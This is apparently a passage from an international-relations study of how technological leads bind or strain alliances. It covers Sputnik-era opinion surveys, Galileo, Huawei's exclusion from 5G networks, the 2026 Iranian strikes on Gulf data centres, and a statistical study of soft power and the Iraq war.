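India, an outside state, gave the clearest verdict for the Soviet Union. The agency suspected that dependence on American protection was pushing opinion elsewhere toward the United States. Turkish newspapers applauded American successes, but most students surveyed at Ankara University thought the Soviet Union was ahead in space. People who rely on a protector have a motive to believe that it is strong, so praise from a dependent ally may be a poor guide to what its citizens think. Pakistan does not fit this pattern well, since it was an American ally but seems to have been closer to India's view.

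In Southeast Asia the agency found more fear that a superpower war would draw the region in. Soviet diplomats encouraged this fear, especially in countries with American bases. Some people there became more neutralist, while newspapers in areas that relied on American forces greeted American launches with extravagant praise. The same uncertainty about American strength could therefore make some people want distance from the United States and others want reassurance from it.

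American officials took the loss of prestige seriously. A *National Intelligence Estimate* covering 1957 (U.S. State Department) found that Soviet science and early American failures had led other countries to look hard at American "power, leadership, and guarantees". George V. Allen, director of the U.S. Information Agency, told Congress that prevailing world opinion put the Soviet Union ahead in science and technology, according to Time's *Face the Race*. A CIA memorandum from March 1960, *Indications of Shifting Free World View of Power Balance Between US and USSR*, suggested that more people were beginning to think the Soviet Union was overtaking the United States in power generally. It called the signs "by no means conclusive" but said the consequences could be enormous. The political scientist Gabriel Almond also wrote about public opinion and space technology for a RAND conference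 in October 1959, whose proceedings appeared as Goldsen (1960), *International Political Implications of Activities in Outer Space*.

These officials had a stake in what they reported, because their agency's job was to improve America's image, which gave it some reason to report that the image needed improving. Its reports also gave Congress concrete information about its work abroad, according to *Records of the USIA Part 1* (2021), a guide to the agency's archive.

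### Opinion of strength and choice of side

People could think the Soviet Union was ahead without wanting to side with it, and the agency's surveys covered both views. For *International Relations (February 1960)*, people were asked how they expected the military and economic competition to turn out, whether they trusted NATO, and whether they wanted their own country to side with East or West. The Globalist reports that enthusiasm for siding with the United States and NATO fell in West Germany, France and Italy within weeks of Sputnik. This is the most direct evidence that lost prestige weakened support for the alliance.

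How much Sputnik contributed is uncertain, because a good deal had gone wrong in NATO before the launch. *Attitudes of NATO Countries Toward the United States*, an article about the alliance's mood in 1957, called the preceding twelve months, which included the Suez crisis and the Soviet invasion of Hungary, the most critical for the Western nations since the Second World War. Surveys taken just before Sputnik are also an awkward baseline for measuring Soviet gains. The Research and Reference Service's *The Current State of Soviet Prestige in Western Europe* (1957) drew on interviews conducted after the invasion of Hungary in Britain, France, West Germany, Italy, Belgium and neutral Austria. If the invasion had lowered Soviet standing, some of the later rise may have been recovery.

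Sampling error could also hide a small change in opinion or create the appearance of one. In USIA (1961), a survey of the same type, interviewers questioned 1,145 people in West Germany, 1,330 in France and 1,283 in Britain, using two versions of the questionnaire. A question on only one version reached about 650 people in Britain. With a simple random sample of that size, an answer near 50% has a margin of error of almost four percentage points, and a change between two such surveys has a margin of more than five, so a fall of three or four points in support for the West might be due to sampling error alone.

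Reactions to the later American success in space suggest that a country can admire a technological achievement without aligning more closely with the country behind it. USIA's *Report Prepared in Research Service, Office of Research and Assessment* studied reactions to the first Moon landing in 1969. In every country surveyed, at least 80% of respondents were at least somewhat impressed by the landing as a scientific development, but general opinion of the United States barely changed in Britain, Japan and the Philippines. It improved considerably in France, which had left NATO's military command three years earlier and did not return until 2009.

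### Whether any state changed sides

Sputnik hurt American prestige, but no government appears to have left the American side because of it. No country left NATO between 1957 and 1962. The Spanish dictator Franco surprised the Americans by praising the Soviet Union, according to The Globalist, but he kept the American bases in Spain. Japan signed a revised security treaty with the United States in January 1960 despite huge protests. Iraq left the Baghdad Pact, a Western-backed alliance in the Middle East, in 1959, but the army officers who had overthrown its pro-British king the year before had opposed the pact since long before Sputnik.

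Cuba is the most plausible exception. Fidel Castro's quarrel with Washington began over land, oil and sugar. But in July 1960 Khrushchev said that Soviet rockets could support Cuba if the United States attacked, and few people would have believed such a promise before Sputnik was launched in 1957. The space programme may have made the Soviet Union a more credible protector for a government that was already looking for one.

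NATO governments mostly responded to doubts about American protection by seeking more of it, perhaps because they had no better protector. Before their summit in December 1957, American guidance published by the State Department urged officials to present the United States and its partners as "united and strong". At the summit, the governments agreed in principle to station American missiles and nuclear stockpiles in Europe. Britain, Italy and Turkey took the missiles. Norway and Denmark refused to host nuclear weapons in peacetime but stayed in the alliance. France continued developing its own bomb, which it had begun before Sputnik, and tested it in February 1960.

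The Soviet Union lost allies while its prestige in space was at its height. On 15 October 1957, eleven days after Sputnik, it promised to help China build an atomic bomb. Mao Zedong took the satellite as a sign that the communist side was now stronger and should press harder against the United States. This view alarmed Khrushchev. The Soviet government withdrew its promise of a sample bomb in June 1959 and recalled its experts from China the next year. Albania took China's side, and the Soviet Union broke off relations with it in December 1961, eight months after Yuri Gagarin became the first person in space.

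China, like Britain, depended on an ally that withheld its nuclear technology, and built a bomb anyway. Its leaders had decided to do so in January 1955, well before the Soviet Union cut off its help, and they continued alone until their first test in October 1964. Britain stayed with the United States through the twelve years it was denied American technology, because it still wanted American protection against the Soviet Union and received it. China did not stay with the Soviet Union, which was unwilling to give it the support it wanted against the United States.

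Foreign opinion had a more visible effect inside the United States. During the 1960 presidential campaign, Kennedy's team obtained two secret USIA reports on declining American prestige and used them against Richard Nixon, Eisenhower's vice-president. The USC Center on Public Diplomacy finds it plausible that the issue decided a close election, though nobody can separate its effect from that of other factors. Kennedy also attacked Eisenhower over a "missile gap", which his administration later admitted had never existed, according to Time's *Who's Got the Button* (1963). The Soviet Union had been first into space with only a handful of missiles that could reach the United States. Foreign publics that thought it militarily stronger had inferred a large force from a few spectacular launches, and American voters and politicians had made much the same mistake.

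India's conduct in 1962 shows how little a superpower's reputation for science counted once a country needed help. That August India agreed to buy Soviet MiG-21 fighters, which gave it a supplier outside the West. In October Chinese troops attacked across the disputed Himalayan border. The Soviet Union, still formally China's ally, at first leaned towards the Chinese position. Nehru turned to the United States, which began flying in weapons in early November. On 19 November, with his army in retreat, he asked Kennedy for fighter and bomber squadrons. China announced a ceasefire before Kennedy had to decide, and India went on buying arms from both superpowers without joining either alliance.

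## How a technological lead binds or strains alliances

Nehru had to ask Kennedy for squadrons because no treaty promised them. A dependent ally has such a promise but still has to worry about whether its protector will keep it and what the protector will want in return. A technological lead makes the leader's protection more valuable and its withdrawal more dangerous. An ally may therefore stay close to the leader while also looking for ways to need it less.

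### Abandonment and entrapment

Snyder (1984), in *The Security Dilemma in Alliance Politics*, described the two main fears inside an alliance using terms he credited to Michael Mandelbaum. A state fears abandonment, meaning that its ally will fail to give the support it promised, and entrapment, meaning that its ally will drag it into a conflict over interests it does not share. Reducing one risk tends to increase the other. A state that commits itself more firmly is less likely to lose its ally, but the ally may then take more risks, and the state has fewer other partners to turn to. Murphy, writing for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, gives the usual example: German support in 1914 encouraged Austria-Hungary to make humiliating demands of Serbia, and Germany ended up in a general war.

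The ally that needs the other more is the one that gives way. Before 1914, France needed Russia more than Russia needed France, so France strengthened that alliance by promising more. France had the advantage over Britain and extracted a firmer commitment from it. Snyder thought that in NATO the Europeans depended directly on American protection, while the United States needed them only indirectly, to contain the Soviet Union. A technological lead shifts the balance of dependence further in the leader's favour, unless the allies control something the leader needs to sustain its lead.

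Snyder also argued that NATO's members could quarrel so bitterly in the early 1980s because neither side expected the other to leave. With only two superpowers, the Europeans had no other protector, and the Americans could not let Western Europe fall to the Soviet Union. Allies may therefore quarrel more when their alliance is secure and complain less when they seriously fear abandonment.

A supplier of technology can also abandon an ally gradually. Gupta (2026), in *What Middle Powers Risk When AI Goes to War*, describes a "soft kill switch", by which a provider slows its responses, lets accuracy slip or replaces its best model with an older one. The customer might never be able to prove that this was deliberate. This scenario is hypothetical, but Gupta also gives real cases of suppliers withholding a service or code. Ukrainian sea drones lost their connection on the way to Russian ships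 in 2022 because Elon Musk had decided not to activate his Starlink satellite service in the area. France sold India Rafale fighters without the source code for their radar and mission computer, so India needs French permission to integrate its own weapons. India had no alliance with France, but an ally might not have received the code either.

### Control of a network hub

In *Weaponized Interdependence*, Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman (2019) observe that global networks for money and information tend to concentrate around a few hubs, because new users join the service that already has the most users and the busiest firms learn fastest. A challenger needs a better product and also has to persuade many users to switch at the same time. Companies build these hubs for profit, but a government with authority over the hubs can use them to coerce many other states at once.

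Drezner (2020), in *The Uses and Abuses of Weaponized Interdependence*, defines weaponized interdependence as a condition in which an actor exploits its position in a network for a bargaining advantage. A government that controls a hub in the network can do this in two ways. It can use the hub for surveillance by collecting the information that passes through it (the "panopticon effect"), or for exclusion by cutting others off or punishing them for using it (the "chokepoint effect"). Britain did both with its telegraph cables in the Boer War.

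A government needs both legal authority over the hub and domestic institutions that let it use that authority. Farrell and Newman compared the internet with SWIFT, the messaging service through which banks arrange transfers. American agencies could make internet companies hand over data without any ally's consent, but American law gave them no way to cut another country off the internet. SWIFT is a Belgian company, so Farrell and Newman expected the United States to need its allies' agreement to exclude anyone from it.

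In 2018 the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and restored sanctions, which also applied to foreign firms with no American presence. France, Germany and Britain objected, but SWIFT, under threat of American sanctions, suspended some Iranian banks that November. The three governments then created INSTEX, a company meant to let European firms trade with Iran without using dollars. It completed one transaction, in March 2020, and its owners closed it three years later. INSTEX was workable in principle, but almost no firms used it because they had more to lose in the American market than they could earn in Iran.

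The 2019 article does not discuss AI, but its scheme, applied to AI, gives the United States both powers. A company that runs a model for foreign customers can often see what they ask it, and US export law allows the government to restrict chips and access to models. But Farrell and Newman exclude from the scheme goods that have many suppliers and need no network. An open-weight model that a ministry has already downloaded is closer to that kind of good, though the chips it runs on are not.

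### How to tell whether an alliance is weakening

Researchers can measure alliance cohesion by joint policy, procurement, spending, voting or defection. None of these is reliable alone.

Joint policy is the easiest sign of agreement among allies to observe, but also the easiest to fake. In January 2020 the European Union's members agreed on common measures against risky suppliers of 5G, the mobile network standard then being introduced, but by June 2023 only ten of them had used the measures to restrict or exclude such suppliers. Procurement is stronger evidence because it costs money. According to the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, European NATO members bought 64% of their imported arms from the United States in 2020–24, up from 52% in the previous five years. The increase could mean that they trusted the United States more, or that they needed weapons quickly after Russia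 invaded Ukraine and no one else could deliver them.

Military spending is ambiguous in the same way. Three NATO members spent at least 2% of national income on defence in 2014, and almost all did in 2025. An ally may spend more because it trusts the alliance and wants to do its share, or because it expects to be abandoned and wants to survive. One has to look at what the ally buys to tell which. An ally preparing to be alone would buy its own satellites, command systems and munitions factories before it bought more aircraft that depend on American software.

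Votes at the United Nations show disagreement quickly. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against a resolution on Ukraine that most of its NATO allies supported. But a vote commits a state to little, and because the topics change from year to year, a fall in agreement may reflect only a different agenda.

Allies hardly ever defect, though defection would be the clearest evidence of strain. Defense Priorities cites a finding that alliances formed between 1815 and 1944 lasted less than ten years on average, while America's post-war alliances have lasted more than 40. A count of defections would have stayed at zero through Suez, the Iraq war and the long quarrel over satellite navigation, so it cannot be used to measure strain.

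### GPS and Galileo

The American armed forces built the Global Positioning System (GPS) and let everyone use it for free. Until May 2000 they deliberately degraded the civilian signal, a practice called selective availability, which could put civilian receivers off by up to about 100 metres. President Clinton then ended the practice, and typical errors fell to 10 to 20 metres. The United States still owned the system and could jam the civilian signal in a particular region.

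The European Commission proposed a European satellite navigation system, Galileo, in February 1999, partly for political reasons and partly because European firms wanted a share of a growing market. President Clinton's decision in May 2000 to stop degrading civilian GPS signals removed the most obvious practical complaint about GPS, but Europe still depended on an American system, and the Europeans continued with Galileo.

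In December 2001 Paul Wolfowitz, the American deputy defence secretary, wrote to European defence ministers to object to the frequencies planned for Galileo, Europe's satellite navigation system. They overlapped with a new American military signal, so if an enemy used Galileo in a war, American forces could not jam it without also jamming their own signal. In March 2002 the State Department added that it saw no compelling need for Galileo, because GPS would meet everyone's needs. President Chirac of France had warned that without independent space programmes Europeans would become vassals of the United States. Later in March European transport ministers released the money to develop Galileo.

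The two sides settled the matter in June 2004. Europe met America's strongest objection by changing its signals so that either side could jam the other's civilian service in a war zone without harming its own military one. The United States accepted Galileo and agreed to make the two systems work together. The talks took place during the worst transatlantic dispute in decades, over Iraq, and no member left NATO.

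Galileo was slow and expensive. The Commission had hoped that private investors would pay most of the cost, but the partnership collapsed in 2007 and the EU paid instead. It budgeted about €3.4 billion for 2007–13, €7 billion for 2014–20 and €9 billion for 2021–27, figures that include a smaller system that makes GPS more accurate. The latest budget comes to less than 0.01% of the EU's economic output each year. Services began in December 2016, almost 18 years after the proposal. Galileo's open signal is now usually accurate to about a metre and is often more accurate than GPS. Billions of phones use both.

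When Galileo failed for almost a week in July 2019, few people noticed, because their phones continued to use GPS. Each system covers nearly all of the loss if the other fails. But Europe did not become fully independent. Its new rocket was late and Russian launches were no longer available, so in 2024 it launched four Galileo satellites on American Falcon 9 rockets. It returned to a European rocket for the next pair in December 2025.

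The EU also treated an ally much as its members feared the United States might treat them. Britain helped to pay for Galileo and build it, but after voting to leave the EU it lost its role in the encrypted service for governments and armed forces. The British government announced its own alternative in 2018 and spent part of a £92 million budget studying it. It dropped the plan in 2020 because a system whose cost 27 countries could share was too expensive for Britain alone, despite its being one of Europe's largest economies.

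Most of the states that built Galileo were dependent allies, though neutral Austria and Ireland also contributed. India, an outside state, built its own regional system, NavIC, alone. Indian officers have said that the United States refused them precise GPS data during the 1999 Kargil war with Pakistan, although there is little public documentation of the refusal. India launched the first NavIC satellite in 2013, but atomic clocks have failed on several satellites, making the service unreliable.

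### Huawei and 5G

In 5G, the company with the strongest position was Huawei, from China, the United States' rival. By 2018 Huawei was the world's largest maker of telecoms equipment, and the United States had no comparable manufacturer of mobile networks. Huawei's equipment was good and usually cheaper, but its lead was not large, because Ericsson of Sweden and Nokia of Finland sold equipment of similar quality. In 2019 the association of mobile operators estimated that doing without Chinese suppliers in Europe would cost €55 billion and delay 5G by 18 months, but the operators wanted to keep buying from those suppliers.

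American officials argued that China could order Huawei to spy or to shut networks down, and warned allies that the United States might share less intelligence with any country that used the company's equipment. Huawei said it would not obey such an order. Governments made very different decisions.

| Government | Relation to the United States at the time | Decision on Huawei in 5G |
|---|---|---|
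| Australia | ally | excluded it in August 2018 |
| Japan | ally | in effect excluded it from government purchases in December 2018, and operators followed |
| Britain | ally | allowed a limited role in January 2020, then in July ordered its removal by the end of 2027 |
| Sweden | outside NATO until 2024 | excluded it in October 2020 |
| India | non-aligned | left it out of 5G trials in May 2021 |
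| Brazil | non-aligned | allowed it in commercial networks in 2021 |
| Canada | ally | announced exclusion in May 2022 |
| Germany | ally | agreed in July 2024 to remove it from core networks by the end of 2026 and, by the end of 2029, from the software that manages the rest |
| South Korea | ally | left the choice to operators, one of which uses it |
| Hungary | ally | welcomed it |

Alliance membership explains some of this pattern. Most of the governments that first excluded Huawei were American allies with close intelligence ties to Washington. But alliance membership cannot explain why Australia acted six years before Germany, why Hungary did not act at all, or why non-aligned Sweden was stricter than most of NATO. Declared policy is a poor guide to what operators installed. Germany tightened its law in 2021, yet the consultancy Strand Consult estimated that Chinese firms had supplied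 59% of the country's 5G radio equipment by 2022.

Cost explains some of the delay. Deutsche Telekom and other German operators already had a great deal of Huawei equipment in their networks and would have had to pay to replace it. Cost also helps explain why many poorer countries, often with Chinese loans on offer, never seriously considered excluding Huawei. Industrial interest is a weaker explanation than it seems. The head of Ericsson, a Swedish company, opposed Sweden's ban because he feared China would retaliate against Ericsson's sales.

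India offers the best evidence that threat perception affects which suppliers a state accepts. In December 2019 its government said Huawei could take part in 5G trials. In June 2020 a fight with Chinese troops in the Himalayas killed 20 Indian soldiers, and the next year the government approved 5G trials that included no Chinese firms. India had not joined an alliance in the meantime, and Chinese equipment had not become expensive. The border deaths are not the only possible cause, since Indian firms also wanted the business, but the timing fits Walt's theory well.

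Britain's reversal had a different cause. In May 2020 the United States barred chipmakers anywhere from using American technology to make chips designed by Huawei. British security officials concluded that Huawei would have to use unfamiliar components whose safety they could not vouch for. Ministers accepted a delay of two to three years and costs of up to £2 billion. Concern about Hong Kong and a revolt by the government's own members of Parliament also mattered. But after months of failed persuasion, the United States changed an ally's decision by using its control over chipmaking technology to make the rival's product worse.

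Since 2025 some outside states have instead moved toward Chinese suppliers. Vietnam's operators had long avoided Huawei, consistent with the country's history of war and maritime disputes with China. In 2025, according to Reuters, Huawei and its rival ZTE won several contracts for Vietnamese 5G equipment, the first of them soon after the United States announced heavy tariffs on Vietnamese goods. Malaysia, whose first 5G network came from Ericsson, allowed the builder of its second to choose Huawei and ZTE. Vietnam's contracts were small, and neither country shut out Western suppliers, so both are hedging rather than switching sides.

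Europe became stricter about Chinese suppliers in the same period, although its relations with the United States were getting worse. Spain cancelled a €10 million contract for Huawei equipment in August 2025, after American legislators had attacked an earlier contract under which Huawei equipment stored police wiretaps. In November the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said he would not allow Huawei components in 6G. On 20 January 2026, three days after President Trump threatened several European allies with tariffs over Greenland, the European Commission proposed requiring mobile networks to remove high-risk suppliers within three years of those suppliers being listed. Fear of China, which had supported Russia's war economy, and a wish to favour European manufacturers therefore explain the proposal better than deference to Washington does.

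Threat perception best explains which governments wanted to exclude Huawei, and price explains much of how long they took. Alliance membership mattered mainly because it gave the United States a way to apply pressure and share intelligence. These conclusions rest on comparisons of a few cases, not a statistical test. Every government that excluded Huawei could buy from Ericsson, Nokia or Samsung instead, so none had to give up 5G.

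### The data-centre strikes in the Gulf

The Gulf monarchies came close to entrapment in 2026 because they hosted the leader's technology. The United Arab Emirates (UAE) and Bahrain host American forces and rely on American arms, though neither belongs to an alliance like NATO. The UAE had also agreed to cut its AI ties with China and invest in American data centres in return for Nvidia chips and other technology, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say* (2026).

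The United States and Israel began air strikes on Iran in late February. On 1 March, Iranian drones hit data centres belonging to Amazon's cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). AP's *Iranian strikes on Amazon data centers highlight industry's vulnerability to physical disasters* (2026) cites Amazon's statement that drones "directly struck" two sites in the UAE and that another landed nearby and damaged a third in Bahrain. Cloud companies design their systems to survive the loss of one site, but according to Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers in the UAE*, the attack disabled two of the three zones in Amazon's UAE region, and banks, payment firms and the ride-hailing service Careem reported disruption.

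Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they chose the Bahrain site because it handled work for the American military. Amazon declined to comment. An American contractor quoted by Tom's Hardware said classified work stays in the United States but some contractors' data might have been affected. Antena 3's *Dronele Iranului lovesc infrastructura digitală din Golf*, a Romanian summary of a Guardian report, says Iranian state television gave a vaguer purpose, to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy. Two direct hits on one company make an accident unlikely, but the military value of the targets is unproven.

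In late March Iran's Revolutionary Guards listed 18 companies as possible targets, including the Emirati AI firm G42, and in April another Amazon site in Bahrain suffered damage, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). In July the Guards claimed to have destroyed Amazon's main hub in Bahrain with cruise missiles, but TechSpot's *Iran claims it destroyed Amazon's main data hub in Bahrain* (2026) attributes this only to Iranian sources. By September Amazon had still not restored its service in Bahrain or parts of the UAE, and said it could not recover Bahraini data that customers had not moved in time. In October the speaker of Iran's parliament warned Gulf governments not to give land, energy or money to AI companies that helped Iran's enemies.

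Responsible Statecraft's *Why Gulf data centers became deliberate targets in Iran War* (2026), published by an institute that favours American military restraint, argues that the United States made hosting the data centres a "loyalty test" and then used them for military purposes. If so, accepting the leader's technology made the hosts targets in a war they had not started. Mehr News, an Iranian news agency, similarly argues in *سایه جنگ بر زیرساختهای هوش مصنوعی منطقه* that a centre serving both the economy and an army loses its civilian protection, a claim that suits Iran, which would like its attacks to look lawful.

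The entrapment is real, but AI may have added little to it. Iran was firing at Gulf states because they hosted American forces, and would probably have done so even if Amazon had never built data centres there. The data centres gave it more targets, and their loss disrupted ordinary banking. A clearer test of AI's effect would be an attack on a country with American data centres but no American troops.

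The host governments did not expel American companies, but the UAE began to reconsider how to build its planned AI campus, one of the largest outside the United States. Six people told Reuters that the plans were under revision, and four of them said the project would probably become a network of centres across the country instead of a single site in Abu Dhabi. Officials were also considering air defences and underground facilities, and two of the six said the most sensitive data might be stored inside mountains. G42, which leads the project, said work was going ahead as planned. Construction has continued on the first phase, a $30 billion complex for OpenAI's Stargate venture, although the site is near an air base that Iran has attacked.

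The UAE also moved closer to the United States. In July Washington let G42, and American firms operating in the country, obtain advanced chips without export licences. The Emirati ambassador wrote in October that his country's commitments to the United States "remain firm", as EnterpriseAM reports. In November the state oil company and G42 signed a partnership with OpenAI, according to UA.News' *Od ropy naftowej po sztuczną inteligencję* (2026). But a consultant told EnterpriseAM that the boards of several data-centre developers had become warier of new commitments in the region, and insurance costs rose sharply.

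The hosts stay loyal partly because leaving would be hard. Natasha Ahmed of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, says in Tiền Phong's *Tham vọng lớn của vùng Vịnh mắc kẹt giữa làn đạn Iran* that Gulf computing still relies mainly on American technology, which makes it difficult to reduce dependence on the United States. Laws meant to protect digital sovereignty have also increased the physical danger, because they require companies to keep sensitive data inside Gulf states' borders, where Iranian missiles can reach it. Frederic Schneider, a researcher quoted in the same article, suggests storing copies outside the Middle East under the owner's legal control.

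### When allies substitute, bargain or leave

Allies build a substitute for the leader's technology when they can afford to make one good enough to be useful and the leader cannot stop people from using it. Europe could do this with Galileo, its satellite navigation system, because navigation signals improve slowly and many countries shared the cost. Phone makers could add Galileo to GPS for very little, and Washington had no reason to punish them. INSTEX, Europe's payment channel for trade with Iran, was far cheaper to create, but the United States could punish the firms that used it. Britain built an atomic bomb alone because its leaders thought a great power had to have one. For most technologies, no ally feels that strongly, so cost decides whether it builds a substitute.

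An ally is more likely to bargain successfully if it has something the leader wants. Europe could offer to change Galileo's signals only because it was clearly going to build the system, and the United States negotiated seriously once the money was committed. The UAE had capital, energy and land, and it got better access to chips even while under attack, though it had to give up Chinese partners. Smaller allies that rent their models and host nothing have much less to offer, as was the case during the June 2026 cut-off of American models.

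Leaving an alliance requires either another protector or little fear of attack. When France left NATO's military command in 1966, it had its own nuclear weapons and West Germany lay between it and the Soviet army, yet it still stayed in the alliance. New Zealand refused to admit nuclear-armed ships in 1985, and the United States suspended its promise to defend the country in 1986, but New Zealand was thousands of kilometres from any likely enemy. The Gulf states have neither another protector nor safety from attack. The UAE would have to replace both American chips and the American interceptors it fires at Iranian missiles, and China is not an obvious supplier of interceptors because it buys most of Iran's oil.

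## Whether foreign opinion predicts what governments do

The United Arab Emirates may stay close to the United States because its rulers believe the United States has a right to lead, or because they have nowhere else to buy interceptors. The difference will matter if China offers comparable chips and missiles. Surveys might help tell such motives apart, but only if what people think of a leading state affects what their governments do.

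### Why governments comply

States follow many international rules that no central power enforces. In *Legitimacy and Authority in International Politics*, Hurd gives three reasons why a state may comply. It may expect a stronger state to punish it otherwise, compliance may serve its interests, or it may believe it ought to comply. Hurd uses the word legitimacy only for compliance that comes from this belief.

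Suppose Washington asks Malaysia to stop local firms from passing Nvidia chips on to China. If Malaysia agrees because it fears sanctions, someone has to keep checking that it complies. If it agrees in order to protect its own supply of chips, it will reconsider whenever a rival supplier makes a better offer. If it thinks the rule is proper, it may go on enforcing it for a while even at a loss. As long as the United States is far ahead and paying attention, Malaysia would behave the same way in all three cases.

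Legitimacy is hard to demonstrate because other motives can look like it from outside. In a later book, Hurd credited the legitimacy of Libya's counterarguments for the United Nations' decision to lift its sanctions on the country. Wong, who reviewed the book, was not convinced, because economic sanctions tend to erode anyway. She raised a similar doubt about the founding of the United Nations in 1945, since small states may have supported the Allies' plan only because they wanted some international body after the war. Thomas (2013) adds habit to these other motives.

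David Lake tried to measure authority between states directly in *Hierarchy in International Relations* (2009). In his theory, a weaker state gives up some freedom of action in return for order and protection from the dominant state. He measures American authority over a country's security by the number of American troops stationed there relative to its population, and by whether the country has allies that the United States does not share. He measures economic authority by whether the country ties its currency to the dollar, and by how heavily it trades with the United States compared with other major powers. Countries that score high tend to spend less on defence and to join American-led coalitions more often, as one would expect if they accept American authority.

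But governments would probably behave the same way if they simply had no alternative. An AI version of Lake's index might count the share of government work that runs on American models, and the UAE would score high on it. That score would measure how much the UAE depends on the United States, not whether it considers American leadership rightful.

### Troops, a court and United Nations votes in 2003

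The best-known statistical test of whether foreign opinion matters to the United States, *In Search of Soft Power* (Goldsmith and Horiuchi 2012), concerns the year of the Iraq war. It starts from Joseph Nye's definition of soft power as getting what one wants through attraction instead of coercion or payment. Goldsmith and Horiuchi doubted that the popularity of American films affects a prime minister's decision about joining a war, and expected voters' views of American foreign policy to matter more.

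Between June 2002 and May 2003, Gallup International asked people in 58 countries whether American foreign policy had a positive effect, a negative effect or no effect on their country. Goldsmith and Horiuchi subtracted the negative share from the positive share, so a country where 20% answered "positive" and 60% "negative" scores −0.4. They compared these scores with governments' decisions later in 2003 on whether to send troops to Iraq and whether to sign an agreement not to hand Americans over to the International Criminal Court, which tries people for war crimes and genocide. They also recorded how often each government voted with the United States on 14 General Assembly resolutions that the State Department considered important.

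| Decision in 2003 | 29 countries with the least favourable opinion | 29 countries with the most favourable opinion | Estimated effect of a large rise in opinion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent troops to Iraq | 21% | 55% | probability rises from 0.2% to 64.1% |
| Exempted Americans from the court | 10% | 31% | probability rises from 0.8% to 5.6% |
| Voted with the United States | 52% of votes | 51% of votes | share rises from 47.5% to 55.8% |

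The last column gives the model's prediction for an otherwise average country whose score rises from −0.41 to 0.12. The model holds constant eleven other factors that could affect the decision, including trade with the United States, American aid and NATO membership.

Goldsmith and Horiuchi explain the pattern by salience, or how much the public cares about an issue. Newspapers outside the United States published about ten times as many articles on the war as on the court, and usually more than twenty times as many as on the General Assembly. A leader who defies the public on an issue it follows closely may lose votes, but few people will notice how their ambassador voted in the General Assembly.

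The governments of Bulgaria and Turkey both wanted to help the United States in the Iraq war, Bulgaria because it hoped to join NATO and Turkey because it wanted influence over Iraq's future and had a promise of $26 billion. In September 2002, about the same share of people in each country thought American policy was good for their country, 15% in Bulgaria and 14% in Turkey. But only 28% of Bulgarians thought it was bad for their country, compared with 66% of Turks. Bulgaria's parliament approved participation by 165 votes to none, with 48 abstentions. Turkey's parliament voted to keep American troops out, after its members had received hundreds of text messages a day urging them to oppose the war.

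The estimate for troops is less reliable than it looks, because only 22 of the 58 countries sent any, a small number for separating the effects of twelve variables. Adding the eleven controls makes the coefficient for opinion more than five times as large, which can be a sign that the model fits a small sample too closely. The simple comparison of 21% with 55% is easier to trust, though less dramatic. The measure of troops is also crude, since it counts Iceland, which has no army, as a contributor in the same way as Britain.

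Fifteen of the countries with published scores were NATO members at the time. All six of those with a score above −0.2 sent troops, but only three of the nine with a lower score did. Austria, Finland, Ireland, Sweden and Switzerland, which belonged to no alliance, sent none, although Irish opinion was slightly favourable. India and Indonesia sent none either. Public opinion therefore seems to have made a difference mainly where an alliance already gave the government a reason to send troops.

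The wish to join NATO might explain part of the result, because the model controls for membership but not for candidacy. Seven of the eight candidate countries in the sample sent troops. Without these eight, the figures are still 18% for the less favourable half and 45% for the more favourable half, so most of the gap remains.

Votes at the United Nations followed blocs much more than public opinion. The French public was among the most hostile to American policy in the sample and the British public was far milder, yet both governments, like every other EU member in the sample, voted with the United States on exactly two thirds of the resolutions. Filipinos had one of the most favourable views of American policy, but their government voted with the United States on a quarter of the resolutions.

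Governments may also have shaped opinion before announcing their decisions. Goldsmith and Horiuchi therefore repeated the analysis using only surveys completed by January 2003, before most governments had to decide. The effects on troops and United Nations votes remained, but the effect on the court agreements was no longer statistically significant. In a further check with just 25 countries, only the effect on troops remained.

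### Why other scholars found less

Peter Katzenstein and Robert Keohane were more sceptical in *Anti-Americanisms in World Politics* (2007), finding no effect of hostile opinion on a range of diplomatic questions, including the Iraq war and the International Criminal Court. Goldsmith and Horiuchi attribute much of the disagreement to definitions. Katzenstein and Keohane used the American government's list of 49 "coalition of the willing" members, which included countries that sent no soldiers and some that had hardly agreed to be listed. Their evidence on the court came largely from a simple comparison by Judith Kelley, who was studying only countries that had already joined it. Monti Datta concludes in *Anti-Americanism and the Rise of World Opinion* (2014) that hostile opinion damages American interests on some matters and makes little difference on others.

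Katzenstein and Keohane also distinguished a low opinion of the United States, which is dislike of what it is doing, from bias, which is expecting the worst of it whatever it does. Opinion can recover quickly. In Pew Research Center's surveys, the share of Germans with a favourable view of the United States rose from 31% in 2008 to 64% in 2009, after Barack Obama replaced George W. Bush. A government that expects its public's anger to fade has less reason to change its foreign policy in response, which may be why few lasting effects appeared.

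Opinion can also take effect late. Spain's government sent troops to Iraq in 2003 and Greece's did not, although the two publics were equally hostile to American policy. The Spanish governing party lost the election of March 2004, three days after terrorists bombed commuter trains in Madrid, and its successor withdrew the troops. In data that stop in December 2003, before the withdrawal, opinion appears to have had no effect in Spain.

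### Southeast Asian opinion in early 2026

Most Southeast Asian governments hedge or are non-aligned, so surveys from the region bear more directly on outside states than European surveys do. For *The State of Southeast Asia* (Lin, Martinus and colleagues, 2026), the ISEAS – Yusof Ishak Institute in Singapore surveyed 2,008 people from the eleven members of ASEAN, the regional association, online between 5 January and 20 February. In the most widely reported finding, 52.0% would choose China and 48.0% the United States if ASEAN had to align with one of them. A year earlier the United States had led by 52.3% to 47.7%.

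The headline overstates the change. The institute gives every country equal weight, so the 67 respondents from Timor-Leste count as much as the 246 from Singapore. The institute first included Timor-Leste this year, and without it China's share would be 51.4%. Weighting by population would raise China's share to about 57%, because four in five Indonesian respondents chose China. Even if the samples were random, the regional figure would have a margin of error of about two points, so 52 to 48 is close to a tie.

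Only 6.3% of respondents said ASEAN had to pick a side in the rivalry. Most (55.2%) wanted ASEAN to become more united and resilient, 24.1% wanted it to continue siding with neither power, and 14.4% wanted it to look for other partners. If they needed such a partner, 37.7% of respondents would prefer the European Union and 34.2% Japan.

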